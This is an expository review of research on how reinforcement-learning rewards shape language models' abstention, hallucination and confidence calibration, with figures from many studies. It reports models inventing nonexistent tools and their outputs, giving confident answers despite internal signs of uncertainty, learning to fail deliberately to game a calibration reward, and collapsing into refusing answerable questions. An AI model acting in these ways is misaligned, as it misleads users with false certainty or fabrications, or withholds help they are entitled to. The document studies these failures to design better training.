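The figure is limited evidence about RLVR because it covers only two pairs of models, and neither reasoning model was itself trained with reinforcement learning. One learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1, which was, and the other, s1.1, also learned from worked examples. The comparison suggests that a model can pick up the habit of answering by imitation, but it does not isolate the effect of a binary reward.

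Kirichenko and colleagues have better evidence from Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Training on example answers and then on preference data, which marks some answers as better than others, mostly increased abstention. Abstention then fell after RLVR on mathematics and on instructions that a program can check. The same happened in the 70-billion-parameter version, so the effect isn't confined to very small models. However, RLVR was the last stage, so we can't tell whether it would have had the same effect earlier in training.

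A model can also invent a tool to answer a request when it should not. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) asked models to do things that required an outside program, such as finding the current time in a particular village, without giving them one. The models should have said they lacked the program, but some made up a clock program and reported its supposed output.

Yin and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that involve no tools. As the model got better at mathematics, it made up nonexistent tools increasingly often. Ravikumar argues that such training teaches a general habit of producing a number, whether or not it is right, and that the model carries this habit over to tasks where it should decline to answer.

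A second experiment suggests that the reasoning itself also contributes. Yin and colleagues trained the same model to use tools, once with written reasoning before each action and once without.

| Model | Acted without a suitable tool when given none | Acted without a suitable tool when given an irrelevant one | Training-task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
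| Trained with reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase has more to do with reasoning than with reinforcement learning in general. The two versions had the same data, reward and settings, which supports this. But the version that reasoned also improved about four times as much on the training task, so it may have invented more tools partly because training had changed it more. Turning written reasoning on and off in a finished model avoids that problem, and the effect was much smaller. With no tool available, Qwen3-8B acted anyway 5.4% of the time with reasoning on and 4.1% with it off.

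### Doubts that do not reach the answer

A model that stops saying "I don't know" may still have information about what it doesn't know. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models often expressed uncertainty in their reasoning but then gave a definite answer. When the researchers let one model, s1.1, reason for longer, its accuracy rose, but it abstained no more often on one set of mathematics problems and less often on another. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones.

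Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on their logic puzzles. Before the reinforcement learning, they fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activity to tell true statements from false ones. They then applied it to ten models that had learned to bluff. Given one puzzle of each kind, the classifier still ranked them correctly 92% to 99% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Training had changed what the models said but left most of their internal information about what was true intact.

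That fits a habit better than lost knowledge. The puzzles were artificial, though, and each had a definite answer that the model could often work out. A model that half recognizes a person's name may lack an equally clear internal sign that it doesn't know the person's birthday.

### Confidence before and after training

A binary reward also encourages a model to be too consistent. If the model answers a question correctly 70% of the time, its average reward on that question is 0.7. The average reward therefore equals the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, and this is the same rule that led the weather forecaster to claim to be certain of sun. The model likewise gets the highest average reward by always giving its best guess, even when other answers have a real chance of being right.

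*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that the best strategy under a binary reward is to give one correct response every time. This is slightly too strong, because a model that varied between several correct responses would earn just as much. But a binary reward gives the model no credit for keeping an alternative under consideration because it might be right, and no reason to be accurate when users ask it to state its confidence as a number.

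Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics and tested it on 30 problems from a 2024 competition, with eight attempts at each. Its average confidence rose from about 88% to more than 98%, and the amount by which its confidence exceeded its accuracy grew from 0.312 to 0.362.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) found a more mixed pattern in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, where they used binary training as the baseline for their method, which also rewards accurate confidence. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and another on mathematics. Calibration error here is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

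| Training | Test questions | Accuracy, before and after | Calibration error, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 39.7% → 63.0% | 0.53 → 0.37 |
| HotpotQA | Six other sets | 53.3% → 53.9% | 0.40 → 0.46 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 56.1% → 72.9% | 0.39 → 0.26 |
| Mathematics | Five other sets | 47.8% → 52.5% | 0.45 → 0.49 |

After training on HotpotQA, the model was better calibrated on that kind of question and worse calibrated on others. Calibration improved on HotpotQA because the model's accuracy rose more than its confidence. Its average confidence before training appears to have been about 93%, and its results after training were consistent with claiming 100% confidence in every answer. It was then right 63% of the time, which leaves a gap of 37 points between confidence and accuracy, and its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right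 answers from wrong ones. On the other question sets, accuracy hardly changed, so the extra confidence increased the calibration error.

### Other causes of overconfidence

These models were already badly overconfident before RLVR. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) argues that overconfidence persists through reinforcement learning because the training can only reinforce answers the model produces. Across 64 sampled answers per question, the researchers found too little variation in confidence for training to favour more cautious answers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that models were poorly calibrated both before and after RLVR. In Damani and colleagues' tests on unfamiliar questions, calibration error was already 0.40 or more, and binary training increased it by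 0.04 to 0.06.

Other kinds of training can also suppress abstention. Wei and colleagues trained versions of their two models to imitate reference answers, without reinforcement learning. These versions stopped abstaining entirely and were less accurate than the versions trained with a binary reward. Imitating examples that always contain an answer teaches a model to answer, even without a reward.

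Training on human preferences may also cause overconfidence, perhaps because raters prefer answers that sound sure. Damani and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Leng and colleagues as evidence that even well-calibrated models tend to become overconfident after reinforcement learning, but that study concerned human feedback rather than checked answers. In Tülu 3, the preference stage mostly increased abstention, so the effect probably depends on which answers the preference data favours.

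Prompts and answer formats can matter as much as the reward. Damani and colleagues' binary-trained model had been trained to give answers but not to state its confidence, which the test required. When they told it to analyse its uncertainty first, its calibration error on unfamiliar questions fell from 0.46 to 0.39, about the same as the untrained model's. Kirichenko and colleagues also increased abstention by describing in the prompt when to abstain. Instructions had much less effect on Yin and colleagues' tool-using model. Telling it not to use tools it hadn't been given reduced its invented tool use only from 90.2% to 87.5%.

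Comparisons of released models conflict on whether training for long reasoning increases hallucination, because the models differ in much more than their rewards. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) found much more hallucination on three benchmarks among models trained for long reasoning through reinforcement learning or imitation. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) found this only for models trained with just one of the two methods. Four models trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning did better than their ordinary counterparts. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) treats the question as unsettled.

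The favourable result is based on higher accuracy on two sets of factual questions, SimpleQA and TriviaQA. Higher accuracy does not necessarily mean fewer false answers. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, both models became more accurate but also gave more wrong answers when they had no documents to consult.

Evidence from commercial models is harder to interpret. OpenAI trains its reasoning models with reinforcement learning, yet GPT-5-mini declined to answer most SimpleQA questions, while the older o4-mini answered nearly all of them. Reinforcement learning evidently does not have to eliminate abstention. Outsiders don't know what rewards OpenAI used, so they can't tell whether GPT-5-mini kept abstaining during that training or started again afterwards.

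## Training rewards that give credit for abstaining

A three-way reward gives more for an abstention than for a wrong answer. In its simplest form, a correct answer earns +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, which amounts to training with a penalty of L = 1. The earlier group of eight answers, with one correct, six wrong and one "I don't know", now has an average reward of −0.625, with a standard deviation of about 0.70.

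| Answer | Number in group | Three-way reward | Advantage of each | Advantage under a binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | +1 | +2.33 | +2.65 |
| Wrong | 6 | −1 | −0.54 | −0.38 |
| "I don't know" | 1 | 0 | +0.90 | −0.38 |

GRPO now reinforces the abstention, whose advantage rises from −0.38 under the binary reward to +0.90. Groups with no correct answer have no effect under a binary reward, but now they train the model to abstain. In a group of seven wrong answers and one abstention, the abstention has an advantage of +2.65. Its advantage turns negative only when correct answers outnumber wrong ones, because the group's average reward is then above zero. The reward therefore favours answering when the chance of being right is above 50%, the threshold for L = 1.

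### Fewer errors, and fewer correct answers

Wei and colleagues repeated their binary-reward experiment with this reward, using the same Llama and Qwen models. They trained both models on CRAG, one of the four sets of factual questions they used for testing. These are the averages over the four sets.

| Model and setting | Reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, from memory | Binary | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
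| Qwen, from memory | Three-way | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |
| Llama, from memory | Binary | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama, from memory | Three-way | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen, with documents | Binary | 47.9% | 50.1% | 2.0% |
| Qwen, with documents | Three-way | 37.6% | 14.6% | 47.8% |
| Llama, with documents | Binary | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Llama, with documents | Three-way | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

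Compared with the binary reward, the models gave between three and eight fewer wrong answers for each correct answer they lost. The models learned few new facts from this training. When Llama answered from memory, it was right about as often as before training, so it had mostly replaced errors with abstentions. When it was given documents, its accuracy rose from 37.7% to 44.4%.

The model trained with the three-way reward rarely abstained when it didn't need to. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it abstained on 2.7% and got 84.6% right, slightly more than before training. Wei and colleagues compared it with a model trained by imitation to say "I don't know" to questions it had failed 256 times in a row. That model abstained on 91.3% of the GSM8K problems and solved 2.4%.

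They also tried giving abstentions −0.5 or +0.5 instead of 0, which moves the confidence threshold for answering from 50% to 25% or 75%. On CRAG with documents, Llama abstained on 15% of questions at the 25% threshold, 24% at 50% and 34% at 75%. The reward of 0 scored best on right answers minus wrong answers, but that is the score it trains for. If each wrong answer subtracted three points instead of one, the +0.5 reward would score best.

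### A separate model for each penalty

Different uses call for different thresholds. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, first tested whether a developer could set a model's threshold through instructions alone. They told 11 frontier models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, even though they got more than 10% of answers wrong.

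They then trained a separate model for each penalty, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. In the main experiment, Qwen3-1.7B solved puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. With no penalty, the model answered almost every puzzle and got about 15% wrong. With a penalty of L = 1, it solved 77.5%, abstained on 19.5% and got at most 3% wrong. Models trained with penalties from 1 to 5 abstained on 5% to 10% of the easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of the hard ones.

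Larger penalties had less predictable effects. With L = 10, the model was abstaining on 97% of the easy puzzles by about step 80 of training but only 10% by step 300, while it still abstained on nearly all the hard ones. With L = 20, it ended up abstaining on every puzzle.

The method also worked on competition mathematics, using a model with 4 billion parameters. Raising the penalty L from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% and raised abstention from almost nothing to 34%. A penalty of 1 reduced accuracy much less. The model still got 87.6% right, about one point less than with no penalty, and its wrong answers fell to 6.25%.

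A developer with several such models can pass each question from the most cautious model to the least cautious until one of them answers. Mohamadi and colleagues got 90.0% of the mathematics problems right this way, with an average of 1.58 queries per problem. A majority vote over 16 answers from the unpenalized model got 91.1% right. But the last model in the chain almost never abstains, so nearly 10% of the final answers were wrong. Without that model, the chain got 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong, almost the same as the L = 1 model alone.

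### One model that follows a stated threshold

Training a separate model for every penalty is expensive, and users may want a threshold that no model was trained for. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model on prompts that each stated a penalty, drawn at random from five values. Its abstention rate rose with the stated penalty, but only by 8 percentage points over the whole range, compared with 34 for the separate models.

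He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, identify two faults in an earlier attempt of this kind, which used GRPO. One is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. Suppose a group contains six abstentions and two wrong answers. Each wrong answer gets −1 if L is 1 and −9 if L is 9, but the larger penalty also makes the standard deviation nine times as large. Either way, each wrong answer has an advantage of −1.73 and each abstention +0.58, so the size of the penalty makes no difference. It can affect the advantages only in groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions together. Such groups were rare and became rarer during training.

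Their method, RLEC, subtracts the group's average but leaves out the division. Without the division, questions with very high thresholds can dominate the training and make it unstable, because the penalty t/(1 − t) grows without limit as the threshold t approaches 1. RLEC therefore multiplies all three rewards by (1 − t)^b, where b rises gradually from 0 to 1 during training. At t = 0.9, the rewards start at +1, 0 and −9 and end at +0.1, 0 and −0.9. Scaling all three rewards by the same factor doesn't change which questions are worth answering. The model failed to distinguish the thresholds when b was fixed at 1, and its abstention rate fluctuated sharply when b was fixed at 0.

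He and colleagues trained models with 4 and 30 billion parameters on 30,000 mathematical and factual questions. When they raised the stated threshold from 10% to 90%, the smaller model's abstention rate across eight test sets rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%. When they restored the division by the standard deviation, the abstention rates at different thresholds became almost identical again.

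This is the best evidence so far that one model can learn to follow a stated threshold, but its accuracy was still too low. When told to answer only if it had more than a 90% chance of being right, it was right 81% of the time. The largest shortfalls were on obscure facts. On a checked version of SimpleQA, the larger model was right only 8.3% of the time when it had to answer. When it could abstain, its accuracy on the questions it answered was below the stated thresholds by an average of 37 percentage points. A model that was right 8.3% of the time at every threshold would have had about the same average shortfall. RLEC reduced the model's losses on these questions by making it abstain more, but the model had little ability to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

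### How a penalty can train a model to refuse everything

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a three-way reward can train a model to refuse even questions it would almost certainly get right. This can happen only if answering every question would lose points on average. In the paper's experiments, the penalty was 4.5, which sets the threshold at 82%. Four fifths of the training questions were hard, with a 15% to 35% chance of a correct answer, and the rest were easy, with a chance of at least 90%. If we take 25% and 95% as typical, answering a hard question loses 3.1 points on average and answering an easy one gains 0.7. A model that answered everything would therefore lose about 2.4 points per question.

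An ideal test-taker would answer the easy questions and skip the hard ones. But a model's tendency to answer is partly shared across questions, so training it to abstain on hard questions also makes it less likely to answer easy ones. The hard questions outnumber the easy ones here, and each has a stronger effect on the shared tendency. Che and colleagues prove that this collapse into abstention would not occur if the model could adjust its tendency to answer separately for each question.

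As the model approaches total refusal, training loses its power to bring it back. Let a again be the share of replies that are abstentions and q the chance that an answer is right. Without the division by the standard deviation, the push towards answering is proportional to

a(1 − a) × [q − L(1 − q)].

The part in square brackets is the average score of an answer, which is positive for an easy question, so training correctly pushes the model toward answering. However, a(1 − a) falls from 0.25 when the model abstains half the time to 0.001 when it abstains 99.9% of the time. At that point, the model produces hardly any correct answers for training to reinforce.

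Developers often add a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence penalty, which grows as the trained model's probabilities move away from the original model's. This penalty pulls a model that abstains too much back towards answering, but the pull weakens when the model rarely answers because it contains the same factor, a(1 − a). Suppose the original model answered 88% of the time. When the trained model answers only one question in a thousand, the pull is about 56 times weaker than when it answered half of them, even though it has moved much further from the original. Measuring the divergence in the opposite direction would preserve the pull, but developers don't usually do that.

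The average reward starts below zero, because the model loses points by answering, and rises towards zero as it stops answering. A developer watching only this number would wrongly think training was going well.

Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B with short trivia questions. The model had to start each reply with a symbol for either answering or refusing, so they could read off its exact probability of answering. On 500 easy questions held back from training, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. By step 8,000, the median was at most 0.00002, the reward signal was zero, and the pull towards the original model was almost zero.

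Three matching runs were identical except that the hard questions had no effect on the reward signal. The median stayed at 1.000 throughout, which is strong evidence that the hard questions caused the refusals on easy ones.

A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model ended differently, with a partial recovery. The model was more cautious from the start, answering only 51% of the questions it could answer when it had the option to refuse. It also collapsed within ten steps, and its median probability of answering easy questions stayed near 0.0001 for roughly 6,000 steps before recovering between steps 6,310 and 7,943. The median ended at 1.0 but the mean at only 0.65, so the model was still refusing many easy questions. The theory allows for late recoveries like this one, but their timing is very sensitive to the conditions, and one run can't show whether larger models usually recover.

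Che and colleagues propose having the model answer every question and report its confidence, and applying the threshold only after training.

### When the penalty stops mattering

These runs did not divide by the standard deviation, so that step can't have caused the collapse. In GRPO, dividing by it creates another problem once answers become rare, because most groups that contain any answer then contain only one. In a group of eight with seven abstentions, the answer has an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty is 1, 4.5 or 100. Training therefore favours answering whenever the chance of being right exceeds 50%, as if L were 1.

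If the model has a 60% chance of getting a question right, answering at L = 4.5 loses 1.2 points on average. GRPO still pushes the model towards answering when it rarely answers. When it answers often, the penalty still has an effect, and GRPO pushes it towards abstaining. The answer rate settles somewhere in between, at a level that depends on the group size. A developer who raised the penalty to make the model more careful on such questions might see little change.

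Che and colleagues prove that discarding groups in which every reply earns the same reward and sampling new ones doesn't prevent the collapse either. This resampling leaves the average effect of each sampled reply unchanged.

### Why some models do not collapse

The success that Wei and colleagues report is compatible with this theory. They used L = 1, so there was no larger penalty for the division to cancel. Their threshold was also only 50%, and when given documents, their models could probably have exceeded it by answering every question. In that setting, the versions trained with a binary reward, which almost always answered, got 54% and 60% of the CRAG questions right.

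On harder questions, training came closer to making the models abstain on everything. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, trained the same two models with the same three-way reward on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Before training, 41% of Llama's answers and 34% of Qwen's were right, both below the threshold. After training, Llama abstained on 54% of the questions and Qwen on 83%. Qwen's accuracy fell from 23.0% to 11.9%, so it gave about half as many correct answers. Gao and colleagues also describe models that came to abstain on every question early in training.

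A model whose accuracy is below the threshold can collapse, but doesn't always. Mohamadi and colleagues used penalties as high as 10 on competition mathematics, which puts the threshold at 91%. Even their unpenalized model was right only 88.6% of the time, yet the model trained with a penalty of 10 still answered about two thirds of the problems.

Gao and colleagues avoid excessive abstention by making the reward for abstaining depend on the other replies in the group. An abstention scores −1, the same as a wrong answer, if any reply in the group is correct, and +1 if none is. They also use a binary reward for part of the data in the first stage of training to build up accuracy. On Natural Questions, Llama answered 42.7% of questions correctly and 16.7% incorrectly with this method, compared with 34.9% and 11.5% under the fixed reward.

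Part of the improvement comes from a lower threshold for answering. In a group of eight where the other seven replies are all answers, answering earns more than abstaining once the chance of being right exceeds about 20%. The resulting model has a higher net score than the fixed-reward model if each error subtracts one point, but a lower one if each error subtracts three.

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the threshold at 50% but strengthens the incentive to abstain below it and to answer above it. It adds 1 to an abstention's advantage if all the answers in its group are wrong, subtracts 1 if all are right, and scales the adjustment between those values for mixed groups. This did better than the plain three-way reward on 17 of 31 test sets in a single run, about what chance would produce.

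The evidence for a total collapse is still narrow. Che and colleagues tested one model family on short factual questions, using a training mixture built so that answering everything would lose points. Their models also had to choose between answering and refusing at the start of a reply, and a model that reasons first and refuses in its own words might behave differently. However, the puzzle-solving models did reason first, and their temporary refusals at L = 10 and total refusal at L = 20 look much like the same failure.

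The conditions for this collapse may not be unusual. Most of the models first tested on AA-Omniscience had negative net scores. Che and colleagues argue that training such models on similar questions with the same penalty would initially push them towards collapse, assuming each model refuses whenever its confidence is below a sharp cutoff. Developers could reduce the risk by including more questions the model can answer, or by starting with a small penalty.

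### Partial credit for failed attempts

Developers sometimes give partial credit so that a model can learn from attempts that nearly succeed. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, found that this can discourage abstention. They trained Qwen3-4B to disprove false mathematical statements, each made by removing one condition from a theorem. The model could either write "NONE" or give a counterexample, which is something that meets all the remaining conditions but for which the conclusion is false. A program checked each condition separately.

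One version of the reward gave between 0.10 and 0.35 points for a readable attempt that failed to make the conclusion false, and subtracted 0.20 for answering "NONE". The other gave zero for both. Over four training runs, models trained with the two versions were about equally good at disproving new false statements, succeeding on average 49% of the time with partial credit and 46% without.

The researchers then gave the models 347 true theorems, for which "NONE" was the right reply. The models trained without partial credit gave that reply for 66% of them, compared with 33% for those trained with it. But when the prompt asked directly whether each theorem was true or false, the scores were much closer, at 75% and 71%, and in one of the four runs the models trained with partial credit did better. Partial credit therefore seems to have affected the models' habit of attempting a counterexample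 more than their ability to recognize a true theorem.

Zouak and colleagues attribute the difference to the credit for failed attempts. However, the version with partial credit also penalized "NONE" directly, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed. Together, the two changes made any readable attempt worth at least 0.30 points more than giving up.

Surprisingly, "NONE" rose from 0% of replies to false statements before the reinforcement learning to 10% afterwards, even though there was no partial credit and "NONE" earned the same reward as a failed attempt, as it does under a binary reward. This is probably because a reply the program couldn't read lost a full point. About 18% of replies to the test statements were unreadable after the earlier training by imitation, so "NONE" would often have scored above its group's average.

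## Training rewards for accurate confidence

A model that abstains whenever its chance of being right is below 75% says "I don't know" whether that chance is 74% or 2%. Someone brainstorming might have wanted the 74% answer. If the model always answers and accurately states its confidence, the brainstormer can use that answer and a nurse checking a drug dose can ignore it. To train such a model, a developer has to reward accurate confidence as well as correct answers.

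### From thresholds to a confidence score

A single penalty for errors tests a model's confidence against only one threshold, t, so we can average the score over many penalties to test it against many thresholds. This kind of average can also serve as a training reward. To keep the largest penalties from dominating, we can multiply the usual rewards (+1 for a correct answer, −L for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining) by 1 − t, which gives 1 − t, −t and 0.

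If the model states a confidence of p, it counts as answering at every threshold below p. Averaged evenly over all thresholds from 0 to 1, a correct answer earns

∫₀ᵖ (1 − t) dt = p − p²/2,

and a wrong one earns

−∫₀ᵖ t dt = −p²/2.

Doubling these gives 1 − (1 − p)² for a correct answer and −p² for a wrong one. In both cases, the reward is the score for correctness (1 or 0) minus the squared gap between that score and the stated confidence. The stated confidence affects only the squared gap, so, as in the Brier proof, the model earns the highest expected reward by stating its true chance of being right.

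The average can also weight some thresholds more than others. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that almost any positive weighting rewards both honest confidence and better answers. For instance, an even average of the original rule, with its full penalty of L, puts more weight on high thresholds. It gives p for a correct answer and p + ln(1 − p) for a wrong one, so the loss from a wrong answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches 100%.

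### Why correctness has to stay in the reward

Damani and colleagues' method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), uses the evenly averaged reward without the factor of one half. The model reasons, answers, analyses its uncertainty and states a confidence between 0 and 1. It receives 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that score and its stated confidence.

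If the model has a chance q of being right and reports q as its confidence, its expected squared error is q(1 − q). So its expected reward is q − q(1 − q) = q², which rises with q. If the reward were only the negative squared error, its expected value would be −q(1 − q).

| Chance of being right | Squared error alone | RLCR |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.16 | 0.04 |
| 40% | −0.24 | 0.16 |
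| 60% | −0.24 | 0.36 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 |

If the reward depended only on the squared error, a model that is right 40% of the time would do best to give an answer that is sure to be wrong and state a confidence of 0%. Damani and colleagues tried this reward on a model they had already trained for correctness. Its accuracy fell to zero, and it gave empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which made its calibration perfect.

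Even with a point added for correctness, some proper scoring rules still reward deliberate wrong answers. If the log score replaces the squared error, a model gains by answering wrongly on purpose when its chance of being right is below about 65%. Damani and colleagues demonstrated this with a game in which a model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. With the log score, the model learned to give an invalid answer with 0% confidence nearly every time, whereas with RLCR it kept trying to predict the draw and was right 34% of the time.

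### Results from RLCR

In the main experiments, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions or 15,000 mathematics problems. Each HotpotQA question comes with two paragraphs that contain the facts needed to answer it. The researchers removed one of these paragraphs from a third of the training questions and both from another third, so that the model would often have good reason to be uncertain. They trained a comparison model with a binary reward for correctness alone.

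| Training | Test questions | Accuracy, binary and RLCR | Calibration error, binary and RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0%, 62.1% | 0.37, 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | Six other sets | 53.9%, 56.2% | 0.46, 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 72.9%, 72.7% | 0.26, 0.10 |
| Mathematics | Five other sets | 52.5%, 50.9% | 0.49, 0.25 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration at little or no cost in accuracy. Its confidence also became informative about individual answers. On HotpotQA, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 69% of the time, compared with 50%, or pure chance, under the binary reward. (Ties count as half.)

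On unfamiliar questions, stated confidence was still off by more than 20 percentage points on average, and calibration varied widely between question sets. The binary-trained model gave 85% to 100% confidence on every question. It looked well calibrated on one set of common-sense questions only because it got about 90% of them right.

The results hold for two other models that Damani and colleagues trained on HotpotQA. For OLMo-2-7B, the calibration error was 0.38 with the binary reward and 0.09 with RLCR. For Qwen3-8B, the improvement was smaller, from 0.36 to 0.23. For both models, accuracy differed by less than a point between the two rewards.

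The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis of uncertainty did. When the RLCR model skipped the analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09, and its replies were less than half as long. Prompting the model trained with a binary reward to analyse its uncertainty lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

Damani and colleagues also trained a model with half a point for abstaining, which sets the threshold for answering at 50%. This model matched the RLCR model's accuracy on HotpotQA, but when they told it never to abstain and asked for its confidence, its calibration error was 0.31. This fits the argument that a single threshold teaches a model little about its confidence, though the model also had no practice stating its confidence as a number.

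A developer could instead keep the binary-trained model unchanged and train a second model to judge its answers. On mathematics, this approach was as well calibrated as RLCR and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. It did slightly worse than RLCR on unfamiliar questions, and it requires running two large models.

### Answering everything and abstaining later

Confidence training could also prevent the collapse into refusal, so Che and colleagues proposed to have the model answer every question and report its confidence during training, and to apply the threshold only afterward.

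Training can correct a model's confidence report on every question, which it can't do for rare answers. If an answer's true chance of being correct is q and the reported confidence is c, the squared error pushes c towards q with a strength of 2(q − c), so larger errors get stronger corrections. When Che and colleagues made the reward flat for reports below the threshold in simulations, the problem returned because training no longer corrected reports that were too low.

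They tested the method on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using the mixture of easy and hard trivia questions that had made the model refuse every question. Coverage, the share of questions with a confidence above the threshold, rose from 0.47 to between 0.78 and 0.81 across three runs. Accuracy rose from 0.43 to 0.69, and the average squared error of the confidence reports fell from 0.27 to 0.22. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model ended with coverage of 0.98 and accuracy of 0.94.

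This is good evidence that the method avoids the collapse, but weaker evidence that the confidence reports separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that reported 69% confidence on every question and was right 69% of the time would have an average squared error of 0.69 × 0.31, or about 0.21. If the published figures all cover the same questions, the smaller model's reports were no better than that. Che and colleagues say these runs show change in the right direction rather than near-ideal results.

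Their reward gives correctness twice the weight of the squared error, whereas RLCR weights them equally. With a weight of α on correctness, the expected reward for an honest report is, apart from a constant,

(α − 1)q + q².

Raising q by a small amount therefore raises the expected reward by α − 1 + 2q times that amount. At α = 1 this is zero when q is zero, so the model has almost no incentive to start improving on questions it always gets wrong. Going from a 0% to a 10% chance of being right adds only 0.01 to its expected reward, compared with 0.11 at α = 2. Any α above 1 gives the model some incentive to improve at every level of ability, but with α below 1 it can increase its expected reward by getting worse at the hardest questions.

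### Comparing the rewards

Tan and colleagues compared a range of these rewards on three models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters. The results below show Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on their version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs and on the medium-difficulty problems in DeepMath, a mathematics dataset.

| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
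| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 39.4% |
| Correctness − squared error | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 38.0% |
| Correctness − 2 × squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness + log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Even average of the +1 and −L rule | 61.1% | 40.0% | 19.2% | 22.6% |

Doubling the squared error gives a model a higher expected reward for deliberately failing than for trying on any question it has less than a 50% chance of getting right. On HotpotQA, this cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as we would expect if the model gave up mainly where it was likely to fail. Some of its replies were "Unknown" with 0% confidence.

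A reward that favors deliberate failure doesn't always lower accuracy. On another mathematics set, BigMath, the same reward left accuracy almost unchanged, even on hard problems that the model solved only about a third of the time. Damani and colleagues found that the log score did little harm on HotpotQA, although it had failed in the prediction game. Tan and colleagues don't establish when a model will learn that failing on purpose earns more reward.

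A sound incentive doesn't guarantee good training either. Under the reward in the last row, giving a wrong answer should never be advantageous, but accuracy on DeepMath still fell from 39.4% to 22.6%. The theorem identifies the best strategy under a reward, but training may not reach it.

Among the rewards that give a model no incentive to fail, a developer can choose whether to punish overconfidence or underconfidence more. RLCR's reward penalizes overstating confidence as much as understating it by the same amount. Tan and colleagues designed rewards that punish one more than the other, and the trained models generally leaned in the intended direction. A developer of a medical assistant might accept some underconfidence to avoid false certainty.

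### Overconfidence about chance events

A proper scoring rule can still produce overconfidence if the training method distorts it. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) studied models that predict partly random events, such as the result of a laboratory experiment. The models stated a probability and received its log score as the reward.

In an artificial task, each of 20 categories of question had its own true probability. A simple model trained with GRPO learned to report 1% whenever the true probability was below 50% and 99% whenever it was above. Its calibration error was 0.24, but fell below 0.01 when the researchers stopped dividing by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. They also trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect the activity of certain other genes in a cell. The calibration error was 0.29 with the division and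 0.04 without it. The share of predictions on the right side of 50% was almost the same either way, so a developer who checked only that would have missed the problem.

A small example shows how the division causes this. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and half the reports in a group say 80% while the other half say 90%. Using squared errors for simplicity, the 90% reports beat the group's average by 0.015 if the event happens and fall short of it by 0.085 if it doesn't. Their average advantage is

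0.7 × 0.015 − 0.3 × 0.085 = −0.015,

so training should discourage them. But the standard deviation is also 0.015 in the first case and 0.085 in the second. After the division, the advantages are +1 and −1, and the average becomes 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, so GRPO reinforces the more exaggerated report.

In this example, the division turns a proper score into a winner-take-all contest. The reward then depends only on which report is closer to the outcome, not on how much better it scores. The forecaster who believes 80% but reports 97% to beat a rival at 90% is responding to the same incentive.

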